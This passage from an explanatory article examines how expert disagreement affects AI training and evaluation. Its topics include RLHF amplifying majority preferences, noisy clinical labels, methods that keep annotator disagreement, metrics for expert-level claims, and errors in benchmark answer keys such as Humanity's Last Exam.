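Reward models start from the same kind of split. Suppose 60% of experts prefer reply A to reply B. Developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that an expert prefers A depends on the difference between the two replies' rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training with cross-entropy makes this probability match the experts' 60%, so the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At this stage the reward model correctly represents the experts' narrow preference.

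The developer then trains a chatbot to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. If π₀ is the starting model and π is the trained one, the aim is to maximise:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and β is the weight of the penalty. The best solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives, is:

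π(reply) ∝ π₀(reply) × e^(reward / β)

If the starting model is equally likely to give A or B and β is 0.1, the trained model's odds of giving A over B are e^(0.405/0.1), or about 58 to 1, so it gives A about 98% of the time. Dividing the reward gap by 0.1 has the same effect as raising the experts' 60 to 40 ratio to the tenth power.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often the trained model would give A.

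| Experts who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

The result also depends on the starting model. If it gives A 1% of the time, then with β at 0.1 the trained model gives A only 37% of the time, even though most experts prefer it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) finds that starting models are often this lopsided, and uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case where one side's preferred reply disappears. These results assume perfect training, and a real run may stop short of them.

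A chatbot that nearly always gives A can be right more often than one that sometimes gives B. If A and B are rival answers to a factual question, with a 60% and a 40% chance of being right, always giving A is right 60% of the time. Giving A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Leaving out B matters more when both answers are defensible, as they may be for psychiatrists with different clinical outlooks. It also matters more when the user needs to know that experts are divided, because someone who asks the same question ten times will probably get A every time.

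Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into two parts, one that keeps the chatbot close to the starting model and one that rewards variety. With the right weights, a 60/40 preference produces a 60/40 mixture of replies. But in their tests, a setting between the usual one and a proportional mixture worked best. They suggest that some of the disagreement in their data was random error, in which case favouring the majority helps for the same reason that a majority vote does. For a medical question, it may be simpler to offer the experts a third reply that explains why doctors disagree, which experts on both sides might prefer.

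### Eleven consultants and eleven models

*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) tested how much a model depends on which expert labels its training data. Eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital graded the same 60 patient records from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable), using six measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's grades and ran all eleven models on 2,600 records from another database. Agreement between pairs of models averaged a kappa of 0.255, and the lowest was −0.01, slightly worse than chance.

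The models reproduced the consultants' rating habits. One consultant gave an E, the most serious category, to six of the 60 records (10%), and another gave it to one (1.7%). Their models gave an E to 11.2% and 1.5% of the new records, respectively. In a hospital, the first model would therefore put about seven times as many patients in that category as the second.

The researchers tested the models on new records from patients who, within the hour, either died or left intensive care alive, with half the records from each group. They counted E as the correct grade for patients who died and A for those who left alive. A model trained on the majority label of all eleven consultants got 25.4% right. Taking the majority label from only those consultants whose grades a model could reproduce well raised this to 43.8%. The researchers recommend checking how well a model can learn each expert's labels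 before taking a vote.

The study shows that a majority label does not always produce the best model, but it is weak evidence for excluding the less learnable experts. Both models did worse than random guessing between A and E, which would have been right 50% of the time. This is partly because B, C and D always counted as wrong, although the consultants had been grading how ill the patients were, not predicting who would die within the hour. When the researchers combined grades from five successive hours and used looser cut-offs, the smaller group's advantage was slight. Labels can also be easy to learn because they follow a crude rule. If a consultant graded every patient A, a model could reproduce those grades perfectly. With only 60 training records, changing a few grades can change a model substantially, so models trained on larger datasets might agree more.

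### Changing only the reward labels

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025; latest version April 2026) reports a cleaner experiment on the effect of labels, though the labels were partly written by language models rather than disputed by experts. The benchmark, MedCalc-Bench, tests whether models can calculate medical risk scores from patients' notes. To make the original labels, GPT-4 extracted the facts from each note and a script calculated the score. Some of these labels were plainly wrong. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have mistaken haemoglobin for albumin, a different substance in the blood.

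Ye and colleagues had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each score without seeing the original label, and generally kept an answer if at least four copies agreed. They then trained two copies of a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on the same 4,593 cases, rewarding one for matching the original labels and the other for matching the new ones. Three physicians worked out the scores for 50 test cases, one physician per case. Before training, the model matched the physicians on 28% of these cases. Late in training, the match rate was 38.4% for the copy trained on the original labels and 51.9% for the copy trained on the new ones.

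The 50 cases exaggerate the typical effect because the researchers chose them from those where the two sets of labels differed most. The gap was 8.7 points on all 887 test cases with new labels, but that comparison used the new labels as the answer key, which favours the copy trained on labels from the same source. The study used one physician per case, so it can't show how often physicians would have disagreed.

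The first copy matched the physicians on 38.4% of the 50 cases, compared with only 20% for the original labels. Most of the labels it was trained on were probably right, and a model can learn a general method from those without copying every mistake. But if the mistakes follow a pattern, the model can learn that pattern too.

### Learning whose labels to trust

REALM, the method by which Ghiasvand and colleagues estimate labellers' expertise during training, gives each labeller a score e between 0 and 1 and assumes that:

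P(label) = e × q + (1 − e) / K

Here q is the model's own probability for that label and K is the number of possible answers. A labeller with a score of 0 is guessing at random. The program adjusts the scores and the model together, without seeing any correct answers.

Suppose the model gives a film a 2% chance of pneumonia and a labeller says "pneumonia". If her score is 1, the formula gives her answer a probability of 2%, the loss is 3.9, and the program changes the model a lot. If her score is 0.2, the probability is 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 / 2, or about 40%. The loss is only 0.9, and the program hardly changes the model because her answer looks like a guess.

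Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on comments that online workers had labelled. With one label per comment, it identified personal attacks with 92.4% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training. In a test on toxic comments with several labels each, training on majority labels gave 66.6%, training on every label separately gave 70.8%, and REALM gave 73.1%, so taking a majority vote had discarded useful information.

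The researchers had built these groups from the workers who agreed most and least with the known answers, and such wide differences in quality give REALM more room to improve the results. REALM made almost no difference on a dataset labelled by trained people of similar quality. Radiologists who have all passed a screening test are probably more like those trained labellers. REALM also estimates expertise poorly on yes-or-no questions, where it gave a simulated labeller who was right 90% of the time a score of only 0.28. Like the Dawid-Skene model, it can rate a well-informed minority as unreliable.

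### The case for keeping disagreement

REALM is meant to recover one right answer from conflicting labels. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) argues that developers should often keep the disagreement between labels instead. In the weak version of this approach, called perspectivism, developers collect many opinions and then reduce them to one label, while in the strong version they keep all the labels through training and testing.

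Basile and colleagues apply this to medicine as well as to matters of taste. Disagreement can show a doctor that a case is borderline, whereas a single label presents the majority's opinion as if it were fact. They also cite work in which models classified medical images more accurately when trained on each rater's labels as well as the majority's. The main drawbacks are that several experts have to label every item and that a model is harder to score without a single answer key.

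*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) argues that soft labels are insufficient because a 60/40 split doesn't show who disagrees or why. Its model predicts how each annotator in a dataset would label a new item. The developer chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men, and the system repeatedly draws matching jurors from the dataset, predicts their votes and combines them into one verdict.

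To test this, the researchers asked moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments. The 16 juries they could analyse changed an average of 13.6% of verdicts compared with a standard model, mostly on comments that people already disagreed about. The average error in predicting the chosen jurors' ratings fell from 1.05 points to 0.62, but this doesn't show that the jurors' verdicts are better. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could choose a jury badly, and that a jury of racists would produce a racist model.

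Jury learning suits questions where the people affected help to set the standard, such as what counts as an insult in their community. It is harder to defend for diagnosing pneumonia, because choosing a jury of radiologists who report the disease more readily gives a hospital no new evidence about whether its patients have it. The hospital may have a good reason to prefer cautious readers in an emergency department, but it could apply that preference directly by lowering the probability at which the system raises an alarm.

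Some questions combine facts with standards. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *A Case for Moving Beyond “Gold Data” in AI Safety Evaluation*, compared safety experts' labels for 350 chatbot conversations with the majority opinion of a diverse group of online workers. The two differed on 34% of the conversations, and in most of those the experts said "unsafe" and the workers said "safe". Wang and colleagues argue against treating the experts' answers as authoritative. That is reasonable for judging whether a remark is offensive. But the two groups' labels matched least well on whether a conversation broke company policy, and the experts, whose job included writing safety guidelines, probably knew those rules better.

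### When the system has to act

Keeping every label also preserves mistakes. Suppose five radiologists each click "pneumonia" by accident on 5% of obviously normal films, at random. A model trained on their soft labels will learn to predict a 5% chance of a "pneumonia" vote on such films. A majority label would be wrong on only about 0.1% of them, because at least three radiologists would have to make the mistake on the same film. Basile and colleagues accept that some differences come from error, inattention or negligence, and list separating these from real differences of opinion as an open problem.

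A hospital must still decide whether to treat a patient, even if the model preserves the experts' disagreement. The juries in Gordon and colleagues' work end in a single verdict for the same reason. But the hospital can choose its decision rule after the model has been trained, and change it without collecting new labels. Suppose doctors consider a missed pneumonia four times as bad as an unnecessary course of antibiotics. They should then treat whenever the chance of pneumonia is above 20%, because at 20% the expected harms of treating and not treating are equal.

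Under the assumptions in the earlier table, a film with three votes out of five has a 50% chance of showing pneumonia, so the patient should get antibiotics. A film with two votes has a 6% chance, so that patient shouldn't. A hospital that applied the 20% rule directly to the soft labels would treat both patients, because it would read the second film's 40% as a probability of disease. If the developer has no CT scans to convert votes into probabilities, the hospital can use the predicted split of votes to decide which films need a second radiologist. Films with a 60/40 split would be among the first to get one.

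## Scoring a model against experts who disagree

Before a hospital uses the model to decide who gets antibiotics, it will want to know how accurate the model is. If the developer has CT scans for her test films, she can count the model's mistakes. If she has only radiologists' labels, some will be wrong, and those errors will distort the score.

### How wrong labels distort a score

Suppose a model is right on a share q of films and the labels are right on a share a. On a yes-or-no question, the model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent:

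measured score = qa + (1 − q)(1 − a)

If the model is right on 95% of films (q = 0.95) and the expert labels are right on 90% (a = 0.90), both are right on 85.5% and both are wrong on 0.5%, so the model scores 86%. Even a perfect model would score 90%.

| True accuracy of the model | Score if 90% of labels are right | Score if 80% are right | Score if 60% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 80% | 60% |
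| 95% | 86% | 77% | 59% |
| 80% | 74% | 68% | 56% |
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Wrong labels also shrink the differences between models' scores, multiplying them by 2a − 1, where a is the fraction of labels that are right. If two models differ by 10 points in true accuracy, their scores differ by 8 points when 90% of the labels are right and by only 2 points when 60% are. Detecting a gap one-fifth as large takes roughly 25 times as many films.

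A developer who knows a can work backwards to the true accuracy:

q = (measured score + a − 1) / (2a − 1)

But she seldom knows precisely what share of the labels are right, and small errors in that figure matter. For a measured score of 86%, the formula gives a true accuracy of 97% if 88% of the labels are right and 93% if 92% are.

The errors may not be independent either, especially if the same radiologists labelled the training films. A model that is right on 95% of films, tested on labels that are 90% right, can score from 85% to 95%. It scores 85% if it and the labels are never wrong on the same film, and 95% if the labels are also wrong on every film it gets wrong. Shared mistakes can therefore give a less accurate model the higher score. Suppose a second model is right on only 90% of films, but the labels share half of its mistakes. It scores 90%, while the first model scores 86%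 if its errors are independent of the labels' errors.

### Why doctors score badly on disputed films

Doctors also lose marks this way when researchers score them against a majority label. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate how many in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*. They assume that a doctor from outside the panel will match its majority as often as the panel's own members did. If the panel split three to two on a film, the probability of a match, p, is 0.6. On N such films, the doctor's expected score is p, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N).

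If p is 0.6, she should score about 60 on 100 films, with a standard error of 4.9, and her chance of scoring 80 or more is about 1 in 60,000. If p is 0.9, that chance is 99%. With only ten films, she has a 17% chance of scoring at least 80% when p is 0.6, and somebody who guesses has a 5% chance.

This calculation predicts how another doctor will score, but a model can score higher. On films that 60% of all radiologists would call pneumonia, the majority of a panel of five does so 68% of the time, as in the earlier example. A model that always answers "pneumonia" will therefore match the panel 68% of the time, whereas another radiologist will match it about 54% of the time. The model scores higher by predicting the vote, which doesn't require diagnosing the patients more accurately.

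### Chest X-rays grouped by agreement

Elangovan and colleagues tested their prediction on 500 chest X-rays from a Stanford collection called CheXpert. Five radiologists had labelled each X-ray for nine findings, and three others had read the same X-rays for comparison. When the five split three to two, the other three matched the majority 63% of the time on average, close to the predicted 60%. When the five were unanimous, the other three matched them 95% of the time.

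The researchers also tested four general-purpose models from Google and OpenAI. The table compares one of these models, Gemini 3, with the three radiologists on four of the findings. In each cell, the first figure is the radiologists' average match with the majority and the second is the model's.

| Finding | Films split 3–2 | Films split 4–1 | Unanimous films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes, pacemakers and other devices | 67% and 62% | 90% and 77% | 98% and 72% |
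| Enlarged heart | 66% and 63% | 79% and 72% | 98% and 91% |
| Pneumonia | 60% and 62% | 93% and 82% | 98% and 94% |
| Fluid in the lungs | 60% and 75% | 76% and 80% | 94% and 95% |

In the first row, the model is 5 points behind the radiologists on the most disputed films, where the vote was three to two, and 26 points behind on the unanimous ones. Most of the gap disappears on the disputed films because their labels are not much more accurate than chance. If the majority is right on 60% of them, a reader who is right 95% of the time will match the label on 59%, and one who is right 80% of the time will match it on 56%. Similar scores on these films are therefore weak evidence that a model is as good as a doctor.

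In the last row, the model's match rate is level with the radiologists' even on unanimous films. But only 24 of those 308 films had a positive label for fluid, so a model can miss many of them and still have a high match rate. The published figures imply that the model found about 11 of the 24, while the average radiologist found about 21 but also raised more false alarms. Newer models may have closed some of these gaps, but researchers would still need the unanimous films to check.

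Elangovan and colleagues mostly report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a reader's positive answers that match the label) with sensitivity. For an enlarged heart, Gemini 3's overall F1 was 0.66, just below the radiologists' 0.68, but on unanimous films it was 0.35, compared with their 0.70. Only six of the 162 unanimous films had a positive label, so the F1 scores on those films depend on very few cases. The published rates imply that the model found four of the six and raised 13 false alarms. It therefore made about 15 mistakes, compared with about three for a radiologist. This is a real weakness, but it consists mainly of false alarms.

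In dermatology, too, disagreement among the reference experts can make a weaker model look equal to specialists, but it doesn't always. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye et al., 2024) compared a model with dermatologists on top-3 accuracy, the share of cases in which one of three guesses matches the reference diagnosis. In one dataset, the model scored 82% and the dermatologists 92% when a panel of three agreed unanimously, but they scored 63% and 62% when all three panel members disagreed. In a second dataset, the gap only narrowed from 23 points to 11.

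### The hardest cases

One objection to concentrating on unanimous films is that they are easy. A hospital needs the most help with the films its radiologists disagree on, so a model that does well only on unanimous films may add little.

Only 11 of the 500 films had a majority vote for pneumonia, and eight of those were three-to-two splits. If a researcher dropped the disputed films, three cases of pneumonia would remain, far too few to test whether a model can detect the disease.

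Cases that are hard for a model can also be hard for experts. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026), dermatologists were much less accurate on skin images that neural networks had misclassified than on images the networks had all classified correctly. The researchers think the images themselves are probably the reason. Leaving such images out of a test would raise both the model's and the doctors' scores above the accuracy patients could expect.

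Elangovan and colleagues want researchers to keep disputed cases and report each level of agreement separately, with the number of cases, the share of positives and the number of experts who labelled each case. This is good advice, but a separate score for disputed cases can't show who reads them better. A developer who can afford only a few CT scans should therefore use a large share of them on the films the panel disagreed on, where the vote is least informative. She should also use some on the unanimous films, because five radiologists can all make the same mistake.

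They recommend the breakdown when a score is below 80%, but higher scores can also mislead. For pneumonia, Gemini 3 matched the majority on 90% of all films, and the radiologists did so on 95%. A program that always answered "no" would have matched the majority on 97.8%.

Unanimity also means much less with two readers than with five. If 80% of all radiologists would report pneumonia on a film, two of them will agree 68% of the time, but five will be unanimous only 33% of the time. Elangovan and colleagues also analysed about 200,000 mammogram results with two or three readers each, and reported a human score of 100% for the cases on which the readers agreed. They simulated that score from the readers' own votes, so it had to be 100% and doesn't show how an outside radiologist would have done.

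### From ranked diagnoses to a distribution

Experts can disagree about pneumonia in only one way, but a dermatologist looking at a photograph may have hundreds of conditions to choose from and often lists several, with the most likely first. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019) describes how one team combined such lists. The team gave each condition votes according to its position on each dermatologist's list, then added up the votes. The combined lists were more reproducible than those of individual dermatologists (0.73 compared with 0.62).

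The usual weights are 1 for a first choice, 1/2 for a second and 1/3 for a third. Suppose one dermatologist lists haemangioma (a harmless growth of blood vessels) first and melanoma (a dangerous cancer) second. Another lists only melanoma. A third lists haemangioma, an ordinary mole and melanoma, in that order. Haemangioma gets 1 + 1 = 2, melanoma gets 1/2 + 1 + 1/3 = 1.83, and the mole gets 1/2. Dividing each score by the total gives 46%, 42% and 12%.

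In standard scoring, the condition with the largest share becomes the only right answer. Haemangioma is then correct and melanoma is wrong, even though the two are nearly level and a fourth dermatologist could easily have reversed them. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, instead estimate how uncertain the shares are and carry that uncertainty into the model's score. They use two statistical models:

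- The probabilistic version of the weighting method treats the calculated shares as a best guess and draws many random sets of shares around them, using a Dirichlet distribution. A reliability setting determines how close the draws stay to the best guess.
- The Plackett-Luce model assumes that each dermatologist picks conditions one at a time, with probabilities in proportion to their shares, and never picks the same one twice. If the true shares were 46%, 42% and 12%, she would put haemangioma first and melanoma second with probability 0.46 × 0.42 / (1 − 0.46), or about 36%. The program works backwards from the actual lists to the sets of shares that could plausibly have produced them.

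In both cases, the researchers draw 1,000 sets of shares for each photograph and find the top condition in each set. A model's score on the photograph is the fraction of draws in which its three guesses include that draw's top condition. The researchers call the average score over all photographs uncertainty-adjusted accuracy.

In one of their cases, six dermatologists looked at the same growth. Four listed haemangioma and five listed melanoma, in various positions. Two image models each gave three guesses, and both included haemangioma, but only the second included melanoma. If haemangioma were the single right answer, both models would get full marks. With the adjustment, the first scored 0.70 using Plackett-Luce and 0.52 using the weighting method, while the second scored 1.00 and 0.99. The second scored higher because it included melanoma, a cancer that most of the dermatologists had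 considered.

The test set covered 419 skin conditions, and the top condition was substantially uncertain for at least a quarter of the cases. Standard scoring typically gave the models higher marks than the adjusted method did. The paper's abstract calls the overestimate severe, but its size depends on the reliability setting, and nobody knows the right setting. At a medium setting, a model's accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable draws, but this spread doesn't measure how much standard scoring overestimated accuracy.

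When the models' top two or three guesses had to match the dermatologists' top two or three, the models did far worse and a different one ranked first. Stutz and colleagues then grouped the 419 conditions into three levels of risk. The dermatologists' answers became more certain on average, because two names for a harmless growth now counted as the same answer. But many cases still had evidence for more than one level, and those cases matter most because the level of risk affects whether a patient is told to see a specialist.

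The method's inventors acknowledge that it measures only the uncertainty in the dermatologists' lists, so if all the dermatologists confidently make the same mistake, it treats their answer as certain. They also acknowledge that it doesn't show whether the dermatologists disagree because the photograph is ambiguous or because the instructions were unclear.

### Comparing agreement with agreement

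Another approach does without a combined answer. Lovchinsky, Daks and colleagues (2020), in *Discrepancy Ratio*, compare how far a model's answers are from the experts' with how far the experts' answers are from one another. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Learn2Agree*, write out a version that uses agreement:

ratio = average agreement between the model and each expert / average agreement between pairs of experts

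A ratio above 1 means the model agrees with the experts more than they agree with one another. By a similar standard, GPT-4.1 did about as well as a physician at grading HealthBench replies.

The ratio is useful because a raw agreement of 70% may be excellent on one task and poor on another. But it can't show whether the model is right. Suppose five radiologists are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, so any two agree on 68% of films. A model that is always right agrees with each of them on 80% of films, for a ratio of 1.18. A model that always reproduces the majority of the five is right on only 94.2% of films, but it agrees with each radiologist on 81.4% on average, for a ratio of 1.20. The second model scores higher because it copies the majority's mistakes.

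Lovchinsky and colleagues report that their models for two medical imaging tasks outperformed the best experts in their data. On this measure, that means the models were closer to the group of experts than any one expert was. A model trained on many experts' labels can achieve this by averaging out their random errors, but it keeps the mistakes they share.

The scale of a ratio can be misleading too. Wang, Gao and colleagues measure agreement with kappa, but before taking the ratio they pass each kappa through an S-shaped function, which turns a kappa of 0 into 0.50 and a kappa of 1 into 0.73. A model that agreed with the experts no better than chance would therefore get a ratio of at least 0.68. One of their models, trained on majority labels for bone X-rays, got 0.76, only 0.08 above that minimum.

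A ratio near 1 is also easier to reach when experts agree poorly. In *USE-Evaluator* (2022), which compares outlines drawn on medical scans, the experts agreed with a model's outlines about as well as with one another's. The average overlap was 0.37 in both comparisons, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the model's outlines still differed greatly from the experts'. By comparison, a model's overlap with the reference was 0.85 on a different set of scans.

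### Holding out one expert at a time

Many studies compare a model with the same experts who supplied the answer key. This favours the experts, because each expert's vote helps decide what counts as correct. In the example of five independent radiologists, each matches the panel's majority on 81.4% of films. An equally good radiologist or model from outside the panel would match it on only 76.5%, and so would look about 5 points worse.

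Researchers can avoid this by removing one expert at a time and scoring both her and the model against the others. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this idea into a formal test of whether a language model can replace human labellers. It needs at least three people and, by their estimate, 50 to 100 items:

1. Remove one expert. For each item, find the share of the remaining experts who gave the same answer as the model, and the share who gave the same answer as the removed expert.
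2. Calculate ρ_model, the share of items on which the model does at least as well as she does, and ρ_expert, the share on which she does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Count a win for the model if ρ_model is significantly greater than ρ_expert − ε, where ε is an allowance for the model's lower cost.
4. Repeat this for every expert. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them, after a correction for running several tests.

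The size of the allowance, ε, can decide whether a model passes. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more. Suppose that, on 200 films, a model does better than a radiologist on 20, worse on 40 and equally well on 140. Then ρ_model is 0.80 and ρ_expert is 0.90, and the model wins the comparison because 0.80 is significantly greater than 0.90 − 0.20. If the results were the same for each of the other radiologists, the model would pass despite doing worse than each of them twice as often as it did better. That may be acceptable for sorting restaurant reviews, but a hospital would probably want a smaller allowance.

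The film with three votes for pneumonia and two against can't count against a model in this test. If the model answers "pneumonia", it ties with the three radiologists who gave that answer and beats the two who didn't. If it answers "no pneumonia", it ties with all five. It ties with each of the three who answered "pneumonia" because removing one leaves the other four split two to two, so neither answer matches them better. It ties with the other two because they gave the same answer as the model.

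On a dataset made up entirely of films that split five experts three to two on a yes-or-no question, even a model that guessed would pass. Calderon and colleagues say high disagreement generally makes the test harder to pass, because the comparisons become noisier, but these films are an exception.

The test improves on the common practice of reporting "no significant difference" between a model and doctors. With few films, almost any model can meet that standard, whereas this test requires evidence that the model is no worse than the allowance permits.

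At least one of the six models tested passed on nine of the ten datasets with some form of prompt. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models that could read images passed on questions about colour but struggled with shape, such as whether a lesion's border was irregular. These models are now old, but the result shows why a single verdict for a whole task can hide a weakness. Calderon and colleagues also prove that the ideal model for yes-or-no and other multiple-choice labels always predicts the majority vote, so a model that corrected the majority's mistakes would score lower.

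The test requires the same people to label all the items, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 of its 20 datasets didn't meet the requirements of the earlier tests. Its version draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. If alpha is 0.60 with human labels only, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so alpha must stay above 0.56. The model passes only if researchers, after resampling the data many times, can be statistically confident that the rise is within the limit.

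They tested 18 models and found that 35% of model-dataset pairs passed with a standard prompt, and 47% with the best prompt for each model. They recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, since below that there is little shared judgement for a model to preserve. They also warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a small group of labellers. If two psychiatrists in a panel of ten apply a different standard from the rest, a model that doesn't apply theirs may raise the panel's agreement.

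### What "as good as an expert" means

A claim of expert-level performance can mean any of the following:

| Way of scoring | A model is as good as an expert if it |
|---|---|
| Definitive test or later outcome | is right about the patient as often as an expert |
| Majority label, with outside experts for comparison | matches the panel's majority as often as another expert does |
| Majority label, grouped by agreement | also does so when the panel is unanimous |
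| Uncertainty-adjusted accuracy, from Stutz and colleagues | includes the panel's likeliest diagnosis as often as an expert does, allowing for doubt about which one that is |
| Discrepancy or agreement ratio | is as close to the experts as they are to one another on average |
| Holding out one expert | matches the remaining experts as often as she does |
| Alternative annotator test, from Calderon and colleagues | matches the remaining experts nearly as well as at least half of those held out, within the allowance |
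| AltRA-Test, from Omar and colleagues | can replace one expert's label on each item with little loss of agreement |

Only the measure in the first row shows whether the model is right. The others show how closely it resembles experts, which may be enough for a developer who wants a cheaper way to produce the labels they would have given. It isn't enough to support a claim that the model diagnoses pneumonia as accurately as a radiologist.

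### Checking a claim of expert-level performance

A reader can test a published claim with these questions:

1. Where did the answer key come from? If it came from experts' opinions, read "accuracy" as "agreement with those experts".
2. Did the experts in the comparison help to write the key? If so, their scores are too high, and the study should have held each of them out in turn.
3. Did the model learn from the same experts' labels? If so, it may score well by repeating their mistakes.
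4. What would a trivial program score? For a rare disease, compare the model with one that always answers "no", and look at sensitivity and precision.
5. How did the model and the experts do at each level of agreement? Look for the number of cases and the number of positives in each group, and be suspicious if they are level only where the experts disagreed.
6. Did the researchers leave out cases on which the experts couldn't agree? If so, the claim doesn't cover them.
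7. Does the claim rest on finding no significant difference? Look for the confidence interval and for the largest shortfall that the researchers were willing to accept, which they should have chosen before seeing the results.
8. Who were the experts, and did they have the information they would use at work? Beating trainees who saw one film and no patient history doesn't make a model as good as a senior radiologist with the full record.

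## When a model contradicts the expert label

A model that scores 86% against expert labels contradicts them on 14 of every 100 items. Developers usually count all 14 as the model's mistakes. That was reasonable when models were much worse than the people who wrote the labels, but as a model improves, the label is more likely to be the one that's wrong.

Suppose experts have labelled 1,000 yes-or-no items, 90% of the labels are right, and the model's errors are independent of the experts' errors.

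| Model's true accuracy | Model wrong, label right | Label wrong, model right | Share of disagreements in which the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 270 | 70 | 21% |
| 90% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 95% | 45 | 95 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 99 | 92% |

The labels are equally accurate in every row. Once the model is as accurate as the labels, a disagreement is as likely to come from a wrong label as from a wrong model answer.

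In 2024, Saab and colleagues at Google reported that their model Med-Gemini had scored 91.1% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They also had physicians re-examine the questions, and found 7.4% unfit for testing because key information was missing, the official answer was wrong or more than one answer was reasonable. The model had missed 8.9% of the questions, so there were almost as many flawed questions as apparent errors, though the model probably matched the official answer on some of the flawed ones.

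### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Some benchmarks end up with a higher share of wrong labels because of how their makers choose the questions. Humanity's Last Exam rejected any question that the leading models could answer. Suppose 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and models correctly answer 76 of the other 95. The filter removes those 76 and leaves 19. It also keeps the 5 with wrong answers, unless a model makes the same mistake as the question's writer. Wrong answers then make up 5 of the remaining 24 questions, so the error rate rises from 5% to 21%.

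FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed errors when it tested its agent on the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It then audited the text-only questions using human experts and AI tools. According to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, published research directly contradicted the official answers to 29% of these questions, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. FutureHouse blamed the incentives behind the exam. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the original reviewers also spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully.

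The organisers did their own check and revised their paper to report a rate of 18% for a subset of questions on biology, chemistry and health. The rate rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed, so part of the gap between 18% and 29% comes from how "disputed" is defined. Both sides also had a stake in the result, because errors in the answer key would make FutureHouse's agent look better and the exam look worse.

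A contradiction in the literature doesn't prove that an official answer is wrong, because the literature can be wrong too. One disputed point was whether snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have ever lived in New Zealand. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* includes both a flat statement that nobody has ever found one there and a reference book's report that people introduced them around 1900 but they didn't become established. Even so, if the organisers' own figure is right and 18% of the answers are wrong, a model that knows all the right ones will score about 82%.

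### Physicists check the answer key

It is easier to find out who is right in physics, because an expert can redo the calculation. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), faculty and graduate researchers audited six physics benchmarks. They decided whether each apparent error was the fault of the model, the grading program, or the question and its official answer. On the three benchmarks drawn from existing exercises and exams, they examined 152 cases and blamed the model for only four. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the official answer was √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the grading program gave the model no credit.

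The corrected scores need more careful interpretation. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% of 202 questions to 78.7% of 116. That is about 95 right answers before the audit and 91 after, so the rise comes from the shorter test. Removing flawed questions is legitimate, but the reviewers looked for flaws only among questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, both on this benchmark and on the three drawn from exercises and exams. A question with a wrong official answer stayed in the test if the model had given the same wrong answer. The method may also favour GPT-5.6-Sol, because its failures determined which questions were reviewed. It gained more than either of the other two models in the main comparison on three of these four benchmarks.

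The evidence from CritPt, a benchmark of research-level problems, is stronger. The official solutions are secret, so the reviewers worked out their own for 56 of the 70 problems. Before they repaired any problem's wording, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on those 56, compared with a published score of 32.3% on all 70. Even if it had failed all 14 unaudited problems, it would have scored 66% on the full set. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in how answers were evaluated.

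Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid such problems in *TheoPhysEval* by collecting 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The team converted the answers to hard-to-guess numbers so that grading didn't depend on recognising equivalent formulas. GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and code execution, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 each.

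Astra's score was lower at first because its answers to several more problems differed from the experts' solutions, and Chandra and colleagues marked them wrong. They then went back to the experts, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in every case. These experts had written the problems themselves, often by adapting a calculation from one of their recent papers, so they were about as well qualified as anybody could be.

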